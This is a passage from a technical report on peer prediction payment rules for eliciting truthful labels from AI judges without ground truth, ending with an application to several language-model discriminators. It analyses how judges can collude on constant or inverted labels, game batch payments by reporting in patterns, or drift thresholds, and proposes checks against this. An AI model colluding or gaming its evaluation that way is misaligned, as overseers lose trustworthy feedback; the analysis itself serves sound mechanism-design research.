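When one label is much more common than the other, truthful reporting may not even be an equilibrium. Suppose the generator is right 90% of the time and the discriminators are as good as before. Both signals are now "correct" on 58% of tasks, both are "incorrect" on 10%, and each of the two kinds of disagreement occurs on 16%. When one discriminator's signal is "incorrect", the other, if truthful, will report "correct" with probability 16/26, or 62%, so the first earns more by also reporting "correct". *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the same problem on eBay, where a buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to be happy.

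### Scoring a report as a prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's solution, the original peer prediction method, treats each report as a forecast of another report:

1. The discriminator reports a label.
2. The designer calculates how likely the other discriminator is to report "correct", given that label.
3. A strictly proper scoring rule compares this probability with what the other discriminator actually reports.

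With the generator that is right 90% of the time, a report of "incorrect" becomes a 62% forecast that the other report will be "correct", and a report of "correct" becomes a 78% forecast. A discriminator with the signal "incorrect" has a belief of 62%, so its expected Brier score is −0.24 if it tells the truth and −0.27 if it lies. Telling the truth scores better even though it will probably put the discriminator in the minority. Truth is an equilibrium because a strictly proper rule gives the best expected score to the forecast that matches the forecaster's belief. The proof requires only that different signals lead to different beliefs about the other report, which Miller and colleagues show is true except by coincidence.

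However, for Step 2 the designer must know in advance the share of answers that are correct and the chance of each signal for correct and for wrong answers. Suppose the designer wrongly assumes that half the answers are correct. The two reports then become forecasts of 68% and 32%. A discriminator whose own estimate is 62% is much closer to 68% than to 32%, so it earns more by reporting "correct" (−0.24) than by reporting its true signal (−0.32).

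The uninformative equilibria also remain. In the example with equal shares of right and wrong answers, two truthful discriminators average −0.22, while two that always report "correct" get −0.10. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) classifies all equilibria of the method for two labels. It shows that choosing the scoring rule carefully and changing the payment slightly can make truthful reporting pay strictly more than every other equilibrium, as long as the designer knows the statistics and the two signals are not equally common. It also cites an experiment in which crowdworkers reported truthfully more often for a flat fee than for peer prediction payments, though nobody had told the workers that honesty was an equilibrium.

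### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

A designer who lacks these statistics can get some of them from the reports on other tasks. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, pay 1 if two discriminators agree on a shared task, and subtract 1 if their reports on two different tasks agree. Reports on different tasks can match only by chance, so the difference measures agreement beyond chance. Later work calls this approach correlated agreement. In the example:

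- If both are truthful, they agree on 68% of shared tasks and on 50% of pairs of different tasks, so each earns 0.18.
- If both always say "correct", they agree on everything, and each earns 1 − 1 = 0.
- If one inverts its labels alone, it earns 0.32 − 0.50 = −0.18.

A single formula covers all consistent strategies. Let x be the probability that a discriminator reports "correct" after the signal "correct", and y the probability that it does so after the signal "incorrect". Truth has x = 1 and y = 0, inversion has x = 0 and y = 1, and any strategy that ignores the signal has x = y. The expected payment is

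0.18 · (x₁ − y₁) · (x₂ − y₂)

where the subscripts mark the two discriminators. If the other is truthful, truth is best. The rule also repairs the case where the generator is right 90% of the time. A discriminator with the signal "incorrect" has a 38% chance of a match on the shared task if it says so, against 26% on a different task, for a gain of 0.12. If it says "correct" it loses 0.12.

Dasgupta and Ghosh wanted to motivate effort as well as honesty. They proved that making an effort and reporting truthfully is the equilibrium with the highest payoff, even if the judges differ in skill, randomise, or use different strategies on different tasks. The proof assumes that each judge who makes an effort is right at least half the time.

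Truthful reporting remains a discriminator's best reply as long as the other discriminator is more likely to report "correct" after the signal "correct" than after "incorrect". If the other discriminator inverts its labels, (x₂ − y₂) is −1 and a truthful discriminator earns −0.18.

With more than two labels, a disagreement can also be informative. One judge may say "correct" when another says "mostly correct" more often than chance would predict. Parkes and colleagues therefore reward every positively correlated pair of labels (*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, 2016). The designer must then know which pairs those are (Zheng, Yu and Chen, *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, 2021) or estimate them from many tasks.

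### Multiplying two determinants

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a payment that makes honesty best whatever the other discriminator does and requires no knowledge of the statistics. It works as follows for two labels:

1. Both discriminators label the same tasks, at least four of them.
2. The designer splits the tasks into two halves.
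3. For each half, a 2×2 table counts how often each pair of reports occurred.
4. Each discriminator earns the determinant of the first table times the determinant of the second.

The determinant of a 2×2 table is the product of the two cells where the reports match, minus the product of the two cells where they differ. Suppose a half has four tasks. Both discriminators label two of them "correct" and one "incorrect", and only the first discriminator labels the last task "correct". The determinant is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2. If either discriminator always gives the same label, one row or column is all zeros, so the determinant is zero.

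To find the expected payment, let D be the determinant of the underlying probabilities, which in the example is 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09. In a half with m tasks, the product of the two matching counts is the number of ways to pick one task where both reports were "correct" and another where both were "incorrect". There are m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different tasks, and each fits that description with probability 0.34 × 0.34, so the expected product is m(m − 1) × 0.34 × 0.34. By the same reasoning, the expected product of the two counts where the reports differ is m(m − 1) × 0.16 × 0.16. The expected determinant is the difference between these products, m(m − 1) · D.

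With eight tasks split into two halves of four, the expected determinant for each half is 12 × 0.09 = 1.08. The halves share no tasks, so their determinants are independent and the expected payment is the product of the two expectations, 1.08 × 1.08, or about 1.17.

Suppose the first discriminator now garbles its signal, which means that it converts signals to reports by some rule with probabilities x and y. This multiplies the table of probabilities by a 2×2 matrix that contains x, y, 1 − x and 1 − y. Since the determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, D is multiplied by

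x(1 − y) − y(1 − x) = x − y

and the expected payment by (x − y)². Because x and y are probabilities, this factor is at most 1, and it equals 1 only for truth and for complete inversion. A discriminator that flips 10% of its labels at random has x = 0.9 and y = 0.1, and its expected payment falls by 36%, to 0.75.

The other discriminator's strategy contributes a separate factor of the same form, which may reduce the payment but cannot change which report is best. If the other discriminator inverts every label, both determinants become negative, so their product stays positive and a truthful discriminator still earns 1.17.

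### Strong, informed and dominant truthfulness

The table below gives the average payments in the example under all four rules when half the answers are right and half are wrong. The column for one inverter gives the inverting discriminator's payment when the other discriminator is truthful.

| Payment | Both truthful | Both always "correct" | One inverts alone | Both invert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
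| Output agreement | 0.68 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Original peer prediction, Brier score | −0.22 | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.22 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 0.18 | 0 | −0.18 | 0.18 |
| Kong, eight tasks | 1.17 | 0 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

A payment rule is strongly truthful if joint honesty pays strictly more than every other combination of strategies, except consistent renamings of the labels, which may pay the same. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment has this property for two labels. A rule is informed truthful if no combination of strategies pays more than joint honesty and strategies that ignore the signals pay strictly less. This is a weaker property because some strategies that discard part of the signal may pay as much as honesty. Parkes and colleagues accept the weaker property for more than two labels, where the strong one holds only for some signal distributions.

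A payment is dominantly truthful if telling the truth maximises each discriminator's expected payment whatever the others do. If an informative peer is truthful, telling the truth must also do strictly better than any strategy except a renaming. Kong points out that this doesn't imply informed truthfulness. Honesty can be each discriminator's best choice even when some joint deviation would pay all of them more. Kong's payment has both properties.

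Even then, two discriminators that always say "correct" are at an equilibrium, although it pays less than honesty. Each earns zero, and would also earn zero with any other consistent strategy as long as the other's reports carry no information.

### Why four tasks are necessary

One task can fill only one cell of a table, so a half with a single task always has determinant zero. Kong's payment therefore needs two tasks in each half, or four in total. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that pay zero on average for unrelated reports and never reward garbling, whatever the signal distribution. It proves that with two labels and three or fewer tasks, every such rule pays zero on average for all reports, so none can work with fewer tasks than Kong's. With four or five tasks, only the determinant payment and rescaled versions of it avoid this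 problem. With six or more, other rules also avoid it.

*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) shows why at least four tasks are needed. The probability of any sequence of k report pairs is a product of k cell probabilities, so the expected payment F from k tasks is a polynomial of degree at most k in those probabilities. F is zero whenever the reports are unrelated, which for two labels means whenever D = 0. F is also never negative, because otherwise a discriminator could gain by discarding its signal and receiving zero. F therefore reaches zero where D = 0 without changing sign, as x² does at x = 0, so it must contain D as a factor at least twice. Since D has degree two, F has degree at least four, and k must be at least four.

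The same reasoning gives a minimum of 2n tasks for n labels, or ten for a five-point scale. If one discriminator uses more labels than the other, its average payment must be zero under any such rule. Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism needs fewer tasks because its guarantee covers only positively correlated signals.

Four tasks are enough for the theorem, but the resulting payment is noisy. In the example, the payment for a batch of four is zero 92% of the time and averages 0.03. Aznag and colleagues derive a version that does not depend on task order and has the lowest possible variance for a given number of tasks.

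### What the proofs assume

Kong's proof assumes similar tasks, meaning that the tasks are independent draws from one distribution, so a single D describes every pair of tasks in the batch. Dasgupta and Ghosh need the same assumption because agreement across different tasks would otherwise be a poor estimate of chance agreement on the shared task.

The proof also assumes that the signal contains everything a discriminator knows that could help it predict the other's report. This assumption is easy to violate. Suppose half the questions are arithmetic, where the generator is right 90% of the time, and half are obscure history, where it is right 10% of the time. The overall table of signals is the same as before, so two truthful discriminators still earn 1.17 for eight tasks. But a discriminator that ignores the answers and reports "correct" for every arithmetic question and "incorrect" for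 every history question earns about 2.07 against a truthful partner, because the subject predicts the partner's signal better than the discriminator's own signal does. If both do this, each earns 9. Frongillo and colleagues mention a similar trick, in which graders base their reports on the first word of an essay.

Their main result concerns signals that are finer than the labels, such as a degree of confidence. The designer might want a discriminator to say "correct" only when its confidence is above some high threshold. But when its confidence is just below that threshold, the other discriminator is still more likely than average to say "correct", so the first has a higher expected payment under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule if it says "correct" too. When signals follow a bell curve, the only equilibrium threshold that separates the signals gives each label to half the tasks. The same holds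 for the determinant payment under some restrictions on strategies. This matters for language models because their judgments are probabilities before a program turns them into labels.

Consistent strategies, which apply the same rule to every task, make the pairs of reports independent and identically distributed, so the formula for the expected determinant applies. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) shows that if the others are consistent, truth remains a best response even for an agent that looks at all its tasks before choosing any report, but that the guarantee fails if nobody has to be consistent. Two agents can report "correct, incorrect, correct, incorrect" in task order. With four tasks they earn 1, the maximum, whereas truthful reports earn only ¼ even when the agents' signals always match. Showing the tasks to each agent in a different random order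 prevents this, and so should having a language model judge each answer in a separate prompt, with no record of the others.

A peer is informative if its signals, paired with the discriminator's own, give a nonzero D. Without such a peer, every strategy earns zero on average, so truthful reporting is no better than any other strategy. Assuming that an informative peer exists strengthens the result from truthful reporting being at least as good to its being strictly better.

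Independence given the truth is the assumption that the discriminators' mistakes are unrelated once we know whether an answer is correct. The incentive theorem doesn't use it. Kong needs it for a further result, that payments can rank judges by quality. Under independence, D splits into three factors:

0.09 = 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.6

The 0.25 comes from the equal shares of right and wrong answers, and each 0.6 is one discriminator's chance of calling a right answer "correct" minus its chance of calling a wrong answer "correct" (0.8 − 0.2). If a discriminator is right 90% of the time, its factor rises to 0.8 and the payment rises to 2.07. With at least three informative judges, differences in average payment are therefore proportional to differences in quality. When models share errors, truthful reporting can still be an equilibrium, but the payment no longer measures accuracy.

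### Why inverted labels can earn as much as true ones

Two discriminators that are each right only 20% of the time have factors of −0.6, and the product is again 0.09. If they report their mistaken signals truthfully, they earn the same as the accurate pair. Their reports also match those of an accurate pair that inverts every label, so no payment based on reports alone can distinguish the two cases.

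Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, turn this into an impossibility result. Their argument compares two worlds that are identical except that the signals have swapped names. Agents that invert their labels in one world produce the same reports as truthful agents in the other, so a designer who does not know which world this is must pay them the same. A rule that paid truth strictly more than inversion in one world would therefore pay truth strictly less in the other. Without outside knowledge, no rule can guarantee that truth earns strictly more than inverted equilibria, and the best it can guarantee is that they earn the same.

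Kong and Schoenebeck consider such equilibria unnatural and risky, because all the agents would have to coordinate on the same renaming. This is a fair defence of Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, under which an agent that alone inverts its labels earns 0.36 less per task than it would by reporting honestly. The defence fails for the determinant payment, because an agent that alone inverts its labels loses nothing, so a group could end up with some members using the labels normally and others reversing them.

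Outside knowledge can distinguish truthful reports from inverted ones. A designer who knows that the generator is right 90% of the time expects accurate judges to say "correct" on about 74% of tasks, and judges who invert their reports to say it on about 26%. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider a small chance that a judge's report is compared with a trusted judge's, and conclude that truthful reporting is then essentially the only equilibrium. This rules out uninformative equilibria, because an honest judge now earns slightly more than zero while a constant report still earns nothing. But if the other judges invert their reports, honesty earns more in the example only when the comparison is with a trusted judge more than half the time. A few questions with known answers are a more direct check, because truthful reports would match about 80% of those answers and inverted ones about 20%.

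## Whether agents that learn from such payments end up truthful

Most theorems in the previous section assume that each agent applies one rule to every task. An agent that learns from its payments breaks this assumption because it changes its rule as it learns. Whether such agents end up truthful depends on the payment, how they learn and how fine-grained their signals are.

### Replicator dynamics

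Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016), in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, imagined a very large population in which each agent follows one strategy and sometimes switches to one that earns more. This model, replicator dynamics, comes from the study of evolution. If x_k is the share of the population that uses strategy k, that share changes at the rate

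ẋ_k = x_k · (U(k, x) − A(x))

Here U(k, x) is the expected payment for strategy k given the current shares x, and A(x) is the average payment across the population. A strategy's share grows if it earns more than average and shrinks if it earns less.

The same equation can describe a single learner that plays against copies of itself, with x_k as the probability that the learner picks strategy k. The exponential weights rule follows this equation when the step size is very small.

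In the earlier example, the generator is right half the time and each discriminator is right 80% of the time. Suppose 60% of the discriminators are truthful and the other 40% always say "correct". Under output agreement, which pays 1 for a match, a truthful discriminator earns an average of 0.68 when paired with another truthful one and 0.50 when paired with one that always says "correct", or 0.61 overall. A discriminator that always says "correct" earns 0.50 when paired with a truthful one and 1 when paired with another of its kind, or 0.70 overall. Discriminators that learn from these payments therefore shift away from truthful reporting, even though most start out truthful, until all of them always say "correct". With these two strategies, the population becomes truthful only if more than 73.5% of discriminators start out that way.

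The original peer prediction method with the Brier score has the same dividing line here, because when the two labels are equally common, its payment is the output agreement payment on a different scale.

Truthful reporting does better when the constant reporters are split between the two labels. If a third of the population is truthful, a third always says "correct" and a third always says "incorrect", truthful discriminators earn 0.56 and the others earn 0.50, so truthful reporting spreads. The risk is that one constant label becomes more common than the other, which could happen if the discriminators start with a habit of approving answers.

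Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, which subtracts chance agreement, agents that always give the same report earn nothing on average. If a share x of the population is truthful, each truthful discriminator earns 0.18x, so truthful reporting spreads from any starting share above zero. Shnayder and colleagues confirmed this for all two-label cases with positively correlated signals. The spread can be slow because truthful discriminators earn something only when they meet each other. In the example, solving the equation with a step size of 0.1 gives about 570 rounds for truthful reporting to grow from 10% to 50%, and about 5,700 rounds to grow from 1% to 50%.

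However, they left inverted strategies out of the model, arguing that these are unnatural in practice and earn no more than the alternatives. Including them changes the result. If a share v of the population swaps the labels, truthful discriminators earn 0.18(x − v) and inverters earn 0.18(v − x), so whichever group is larger takes over. Half of all runs would end in inversion if the starting shares were chosen uniformly at random. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for language models, which learn the ordinary meanings of "correct" and "incorrect" before the game begins.

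### Basins estimated from peer grading

Shnayder and colleagues compared payments on realistic signals using 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses, in which students graded each other's work. The data covered 104 questions, most graded on a scale of three or four points. For each question, the researchers estimated how common each level of quality was and how likely a student was to give each grade at that level. They then drew 100 random starting points per question and used the share that led to truthful reporting to estimate the size of the truthful basin of attraction.

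Under output agreement and the original peer prediction method, agents often drifted to uninformative reporting. In one of the simpler two-label models, this happened under output agreement even when at least half the population started out truthful. On the course data, agents learned to report truthfully from a far larger share of starting points under correlated agreement, the version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment that rewards every positively correlated pair of labels.

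Rewarding only identical labels works less well on longer scales. In one of the models that Shnayder and colleagues set up by hand, 30% of answers are wrong, 30% are partly right and 40% are right, and judges often confuse the first two kinds. A judge who sees a wrong answer gets the signal "wrong" 50% of the time, "partly right" 40% of the time and "right" 10% of the time. For partly right answers, the chances of "wrong" and "partly right" are swapped, and right answers give the signal "right" 80% of the time. If all judges are truthful, each earns 0.18 per task. If they all report "wrong" for both lower grades, they match more often and each earns 0.24. From almost every starting point, the population learned to merge the two grades.

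Correlated agreement pays 0.24 for both truth-telling and merging, because it also rewards a report of "wrong" paired with a report of "partly right". Merging therefore loses its advantage, but truth isn't strictly better. The simulations broke such ties by applying a tiny penalty to every untruthful strategy that still uses the signal. The justification given is that honesty requires less strategic thought. This is plausible for students, but it doesn't apply to a training algorithm unless the designer adds the penalty.

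Studying how agents learn can also reveal weaknesses in a payment rule that don't show up when only its equilibria are listed. A 2009 rule by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings compares each report with three others on the same task. If those three agree, the rule pays an agent nothing for matching them and a little for disagreeing, so it is not an equilibrium for everyone to always give the same label. In the simulations, nearly all agents still settled on the same label.

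Another payment, by Goran Radanovic and Faltings, compares how common a label is among peers on the same task with how common it is overall. It performed very well in the theoretical case of unlimited peers per task. With three peers, its truthful basins were smaller, and in the two-label models constant reporting could remain attractive even with 16 peers. Panels of language model judges are usually small, so the three-peer result is more relevant to them.

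These comparisons have two main weaknesses. The researchers could see only the students' reports and had to assume that those reports resembled the students' honest signals. Replicator dynamics leaves out random variation in payments, which may matter a lot when only a few agents learn from a few tasks.

### Why no-regret learning is not enough

In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) proved results about two individual learners, A and B. In every round, both receive a signal about the same new task and choose one of four options: report the signal truthfully, invert it, say "correct" regardless of the signal, or say "incorrect" regardless of the signal. The mechanism then pays them according to their recent reports.

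Even a good payment does not guarantee that every pair of no-regret learners ends up truthful. Under correlated agreement, for example, if both agents always say "correct", each earns zero. Each would also have earned zero with any other option, so neither has any regret.

A designer could respond with a payment that punishes constant reports. Feng and colleagues proved that this can't solve the problem in general. For every payment that depends on a bounded number of recent rounds, some pair of learning algorithms has no regret but never becomes truthful. They proved it by constructing such a pair:

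1. Each agent divides the rounds into blocks of length 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. Before a block starts, the agent generates fake signals at random. These have the same overall frequencies as its real signals but no connection to the tasks.
3. The agent picks one of the four options by exponential weights, applies it to the fake signals and commits to the resulting reports for the whole block.
4. After the block, it calculates what each option would have earned on average with fake signals and updates the weights.

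Exponential weights guarantees that the agent has little regret compared with applying any fixed option to fake signals. B's reports don't depend on the tasks, so A's real signals predict those reports no better than its fake ones do. A would have earned the same on average by reporting its real signals truthfully, so ignoring them adds nothing to its expected regret. Some payments depend on reports from two neighbouring blocks, but these payments become a negligible fraction of the total as the blocks get longer. Total regret after T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so regret per round shrinks to zero.

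The theorem's regret condition applies only to the agent's actual partner. Requiring low regret against every possible partner would still not guarantee truthful reports. The agents could agree on a sequence of meaningless reports with low regret, and each could follow it as long as the other does, switching to a standard no-regret rule if the other deviates.

This result shows that the no-regret condition allows such collusion, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it. A proof of truthful learning therefore has to assume something more specific about the algorithm than no regret. Feng and colleagues showed that the converse holds under correlated agreement, where agents that converge to truthful reporting have no regret.

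### Learners that follow their accumulated rewards

Their positive result concerns a family of reward-based learners. Such a learner keeps a running total for each of the four options, recording what that option would have earned against the partner's actual reports. A fixed function f turns the four totals into the probabilities of choosing each option in the next round. The function must meet three conditions:

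- It treats the options alike, so swapping two totals swaps their probabilities.
- An option with a higher total never has a lower probability.
- As one option's lead over all the others grows without limit, its probability approaches 1.

This family includes exponential weights with a constant step size. It also includes follow the leader, which always picks the option with the highest total but is not a no-regret rule in general. It excludes rules whose step size shrinks over time, because f must stay the same in every round.

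The theorem applies to correlated agreement with two labels, where the deduction for chance agreement compares an agent's report with the other agent's report on the previous task. Its assumptions are that signals for different tasks are drawn independently from one distribution, that every pair of signals has a positive probability, and that each kind of match is more common than each kind of mismatch. If both agents are reward-based learners that meet one further condition, explained below, then with probability one they eventually settle on the same informative option, either reporting truthfully forever or inverting their signals forever.

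Feng and colleagues call both outcomes "truthful convergence" because no payment based on reports alone can distinguish them. In this report, only one of them counts as truthful. The theorem gives no reason to expect the truthful outcome more often than the other. Because f treats the options alike, each learner begins with a 25% probability on every option. In the example with equally common labels, swapping the names of the signals leaves the process unchanged, so exactly half of the runs end in joint inversion. If several pairs of agents learn separately, some pairs may end up truthful and others inverted.

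An initial bias toward truthful reporting should improve these odds, and a pretrained language model would have one. But the theorem as stated doesn't cover that case, because it requires f to treat the options alike.

The condition on matches also excludes the example with a generator that is right 90% of the time, because a match on "incorrect" is rarer there than either kind of mismatch. Truthful reporting is still an equilibrium in that example. The proof seems to require only that the determinant of the signal table is positive, as it is in this case, so the condition may be stricter than necessary.

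A more practical limit is that each learner needs the payments that all four options would have earned. A program can calculate these from the agent's signal and the partner's reports. Standard reinforcement learning of a language model uses only the reward for the output the model produced, which gives much noisier information about the alternatives.

### How the proof works

An agent that always says "correct" gains 1 when its partner switches to "correct" and loses 1 when its partner switches away, so its running total stays between −1 and 1. The same is true of always saying "incorrect". The totals for truth and inversion are always opposite, because whenever one gains 1 the other loses 1. The process can therefore be followed with one number per agent, its total for truthful reporting. The agent will almost certainly be truthful if this number is large and positive, and will almost certainly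 invert if it is large and negative.

The proof then has four steps:

1. **The constant options cannot take over.** Since their totals stay small, either truth or inversion always has at least a tied highest total. That option has a probability of at least ¼.
2. **The agents cannot stay on opposite sides.** Suppose A has a large total for truth and B has a large total for inversion. Their reports now match less often than chance, so both are losing money. In the running example, each agent's total for its favoured option falls by an average of 0.18 per round. Like a gambler in a losing game, at least one of them eventually uses up its lead.
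3. **They sometimes get onto the same side.** Whenever the agents are not firmly on opposite sides, there is a specific sequence of signals and choices that gives both a large lead for the same option. The sequence has a bounded length and a positive probability, and the agents have infinitely many chances to complete it.
4. **Being on the same side reinforces itself.** Once both agents favour truth, or both favour inversion, their reports match more often than chance, and each one's lead grows by 0.18 per round on average. Bad luck can still erase it, but the larger the lead, the less likely this becomes. If it happens, the agents get another chance, and eventually one of the leads lasts forever.

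The argument gives no useful estimate of how long learning takes. Step 3 computes a lower bound on the probability of the lucky sequence by multiplying together one small factor per round. In the running example, each factor is 0.01 and the sequence may last more than 11,000 rounds, so the bound can be below 10^(−20,000). Actual learning is surely much faster than this bound suggests, since many other sequences would also work, but the theorem doesn't establish how much faster.

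### The correction to the theorem

The current version of the paper corrects the one published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2022. Sergey Alexeev found a problem with the earlier version's claim that the agents' actual choices converge. That version required only that the probability of the leading option approach 1, which is too weak.

Suppose an agent departs from its leading option with probability 1/x when the lead is x. The lead grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so the expected number of departures is roughly proportional to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without bound. The agent would depart less and less often but never stop. Follow the perturbed leader, which adds random noise to each option's total before picking the highest, can behave this way if very large noise values are common enough.

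Feng and colleagues therefore added a summability condition. There must be a function q(x) that never increases, bounds the probability of choosing any other option when the lead is x, and satisfies

∫₁^∞ q(x) dx < ∞

The expected number of further departures is then finite, so at some point they end.

Exponential weights with constant step size β meets this condition. If the leading option is ahead by x, each of the three others has at most e^(−βx) times the leader's weight, so their combined probability is at most 3e^(−βx). The integral of that bound from x = 1 to infinity is 3e^(−β)/β, or about 1.1 for β = 1. If the lead starts at zero and grows by 0.18 per round, then with β = 1 the expected number of departures from the leading option in all later rounds is at most about 15.

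Without the extra condition, the proof still shows that both agents' probabilities of choosing the same informative option approach 1. The lack of this condition matters very little to a developer who deploys the final model, because departures from that option become arbitrarily rare.

The correction also affects the simulations, which ran several learning rules for 800 rounds, 400 times each. The paper originally listed probabilities for the four signal pairs that added up to 1.2, but the code used 40% for one kind of match and 20% for each of the other three pairs. The second kind of match was therefore no more common than either mismatch, so the signals did not meet the theorem's assumptions. The measure of success also counted runs in which both agents settled on the same constant report. Feng and colleagues now present the graphs only as illustrations of behaviour over a limited number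 of rounds.

### When the signal is a degree of confidence

All these results treat the signal as a label. But a language model's judgment starts as a probability, and training can gradually move the threshold that turns it into a label. None of Feng and colleagues' four options allows the threshold to move this way.

Frongillo and colleagues studied this problem with signals that can be any real number. In their main example, each agent's signal is the answer's quality plus the agent's own noise, both drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The designer announces a threshold, and agents are supposed to say "correct" whenever their signal is above it.

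Suppose the threshold is 0.1, the payment is output agreement, and an agent has a signal of 0.11. Its truthful report is "correct". But half the variation in its signal is noise, so its best estimate of the other agent's signal is only 0.055. The chance that the other signal exceeds 0.1 is about 48.5%, and the agent earns slightly more by saying "incorrect". An agent that knew only that its signal was above 0.1 would put that chance at 64% and report truthfully. The incentive to deviate appears only when agents know how close they are to the threshold.

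If everyone else uses the threshold 0.1, the best reply is 0.2, and if everyone else uses 0.2, it is 0.4. Frongillo and colleagues assume that a small fraction of agents switches to the best reply at each moment, so that

τ̇ = τ̂ − τ

where τ is the current threshold and τ̂ is the best reply to it. (They note that this simplifies the true dynamics, because after the first switches the agents face a mixture of thresholds.) Starting from 0.1, the threshold rises without limit until everyone says "incorrect". Starting from −0.1, it falls until everyone says "correct". The threshold 0 is an equilibrium, but the smallest error pushes the agents away from it. Informative reporting, which had a modest basin under output agreement in Shnayder and colleagues' model, has none here.

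Other payments move the threshold back towards the middle. The table shows the best reply, calculated from the paper's formulas, when everyone else uses a threshold of 0.1.

| Payment | Best reply to 0.1 | Where the threshold ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.200 | One label for every answer |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 0.027 | 0, half the answers get each label |
| Kong's determinant payment | 0.027 | 0, half the answers get each label |
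| Robust Bayesian truth serum | 0.038 | 0, half the answers get each label |

The figure for the determinant payment assumes that agents consider only threshold strategies. In the robust Bayesian truth serum, each agent also predicts how often others will say "correct". The mechanism takes another agent's prediction, nudges it up or down according to the first agent's label, and scores the result against a third agent's report. It approaches the middle more slowly than Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment does. (The paper's main text gives the opposite order, but its proof agrees with the table.)

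Learning under these three payments therefore avoids uninformative reporting, but the designer cannot control what the labels mean. Suppose a language model's confidence follows a bell curve, and the model labels 70% of answers "correct" under a neutral prompt. Training moves the threshold until the model labels only 50% "correct". Its reports no longer match its original signals on the 20% of answers whose labels changed, even though each step of the change seemed profitable at the time. If 90% of the answers are in fact right, the model will label at least 40% of all answers "incorrect" when they are right.

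Graded signals also weaken the determinant payment when agents can look at a whole batch before reporting. Frongillo and colleagues give the example of an agent with the signals 10, −10, −10 and −1 on four tasks, with a threshold of 0. A truthful agent would report "correct" for the first task and "incorrect" for the other three. The last two tasks would then have the same label, so their determinant would be zero and the agent would be certain to earn nothing. If it changes the last report to "correct", it has about a 28% chance of earning 1 and almost no risk of a loss. With binary signals, such a change would have an expected gain of zero. Putting each task in a separate prompt would prevent this, but would not stop the threshold from drifting.

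The shape of the distribution also matters. If the answers fall into two well-separated groups and the agents' noise is small, output agreement has a stable threshold between the groups, and the signals behave almost like labels again. A model that is nearly always very sure one way or the other would be close to this case. With three well-separated groups, Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment has two stable thresholds, and the designer can choose which one to start near. In either case, the designer has no control over the distribution and may not know its shape.

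Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for finer grades and combining them afterwards. With four grades, a version of correlated agreement that rewards both identical and neighbouring grades leads the agents in the main example to thresholds of about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The designer can then count the top one, two or three grades as "correct", which labels about 30%, 50% or 70% of answers "correct". Learning still determines where these cutoffs are. Rewarding only identical grades is less reliable. With three grades, agents keep using the middle one only if the variance of the noise is at most about two thirds of the variance in quality, and with four grades the limit is about a quarter.

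## Peer elicitation games among several language model judges

Chen and colleagues' peer elicitation game, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, applies Kong's determinant payment to language models. Several discriminators label a generator's answers, a program rewards each discriminator by comparing its labels with the others', and a learning rule adjusts all the policies. Chen and colleagues state that the policies in use, not only their averages, converge to a truthful Nash equilibrium. No-regret learning alone allows agents to collude forever, so such a result would need some special feature of this game.

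### How a round works

In the experiments, the generator is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The three discriminators are a second copy of that model ("Qwen" below), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B ("R1-Distill") and deepseek-llm-7b-chat ("DeepSeek-chat"). Each has about seven billion parameters. They play ten rounds on the same batch of eight questions:

1. The generator receives each question with an instruction to answer correctly or incorrectly, as in the consensus game.
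2. Each discriminator labels every answer "correct" or "incorrect" without access to the other labels.
3. A program splits the batch into two halves. For each pair of discriminators, it counts the pairs of labels in each half and multiplies the determinants of the two tables. A discriminator's payment is the sum of these products over its two peers.
4. The learning rule moves each discriminator's policy towards a higher expected payment.
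5. The majority label for each answer becomes the consensus label. The generator earns 1 if this label matches its instruction, and its policy moves too.

The generator's reward can depend on the truth only through the discriminators' labels. If all the discriminators inverted their labels, a generator given the instruction "correct" would earn a reward of 1 for wrong answers.

Chen and colleagues show one batch from ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. In the table, C stands for "correct" and I for "incorrect", and each arrow points from the label before the game to the label after it.

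| Question | Generator's answer | Qwen | R1-Distill | DeepSeek-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | I → C | I → C | C → I |
| 2 | wrong | C → C | C → C | C → I |
| 3 | right | C → C | C → C | I → I |
| 4 | right | C → C | C → C | C → C |
| 5 | right | C → C | C → C | C → C |
| 6 | right | I → C | I → C | I → C |
| 7 | wrong | I → C | C → C | I → C |
| 8 | right | C → C | C → C | C → C |

Suppose questions 1 to 4 form one half and questions 5 to 8 the other. Before the game, Qwen and R1-Distill agree on the whole first half, with three answers labelled "correct" and one "incorrect", so the determinant is 3 × 1 = 3. The determinant for the second half is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2, and the product of the two is 6. The same calculation gives −4 for Qwen and DeepSeek-chat, and −2 for R1-Distill and DeepSeek-chat. Adding each model's two products gives payments of 2 for Qwen, 4 for R1-Distill and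 −6 for DeepSeek-chat.

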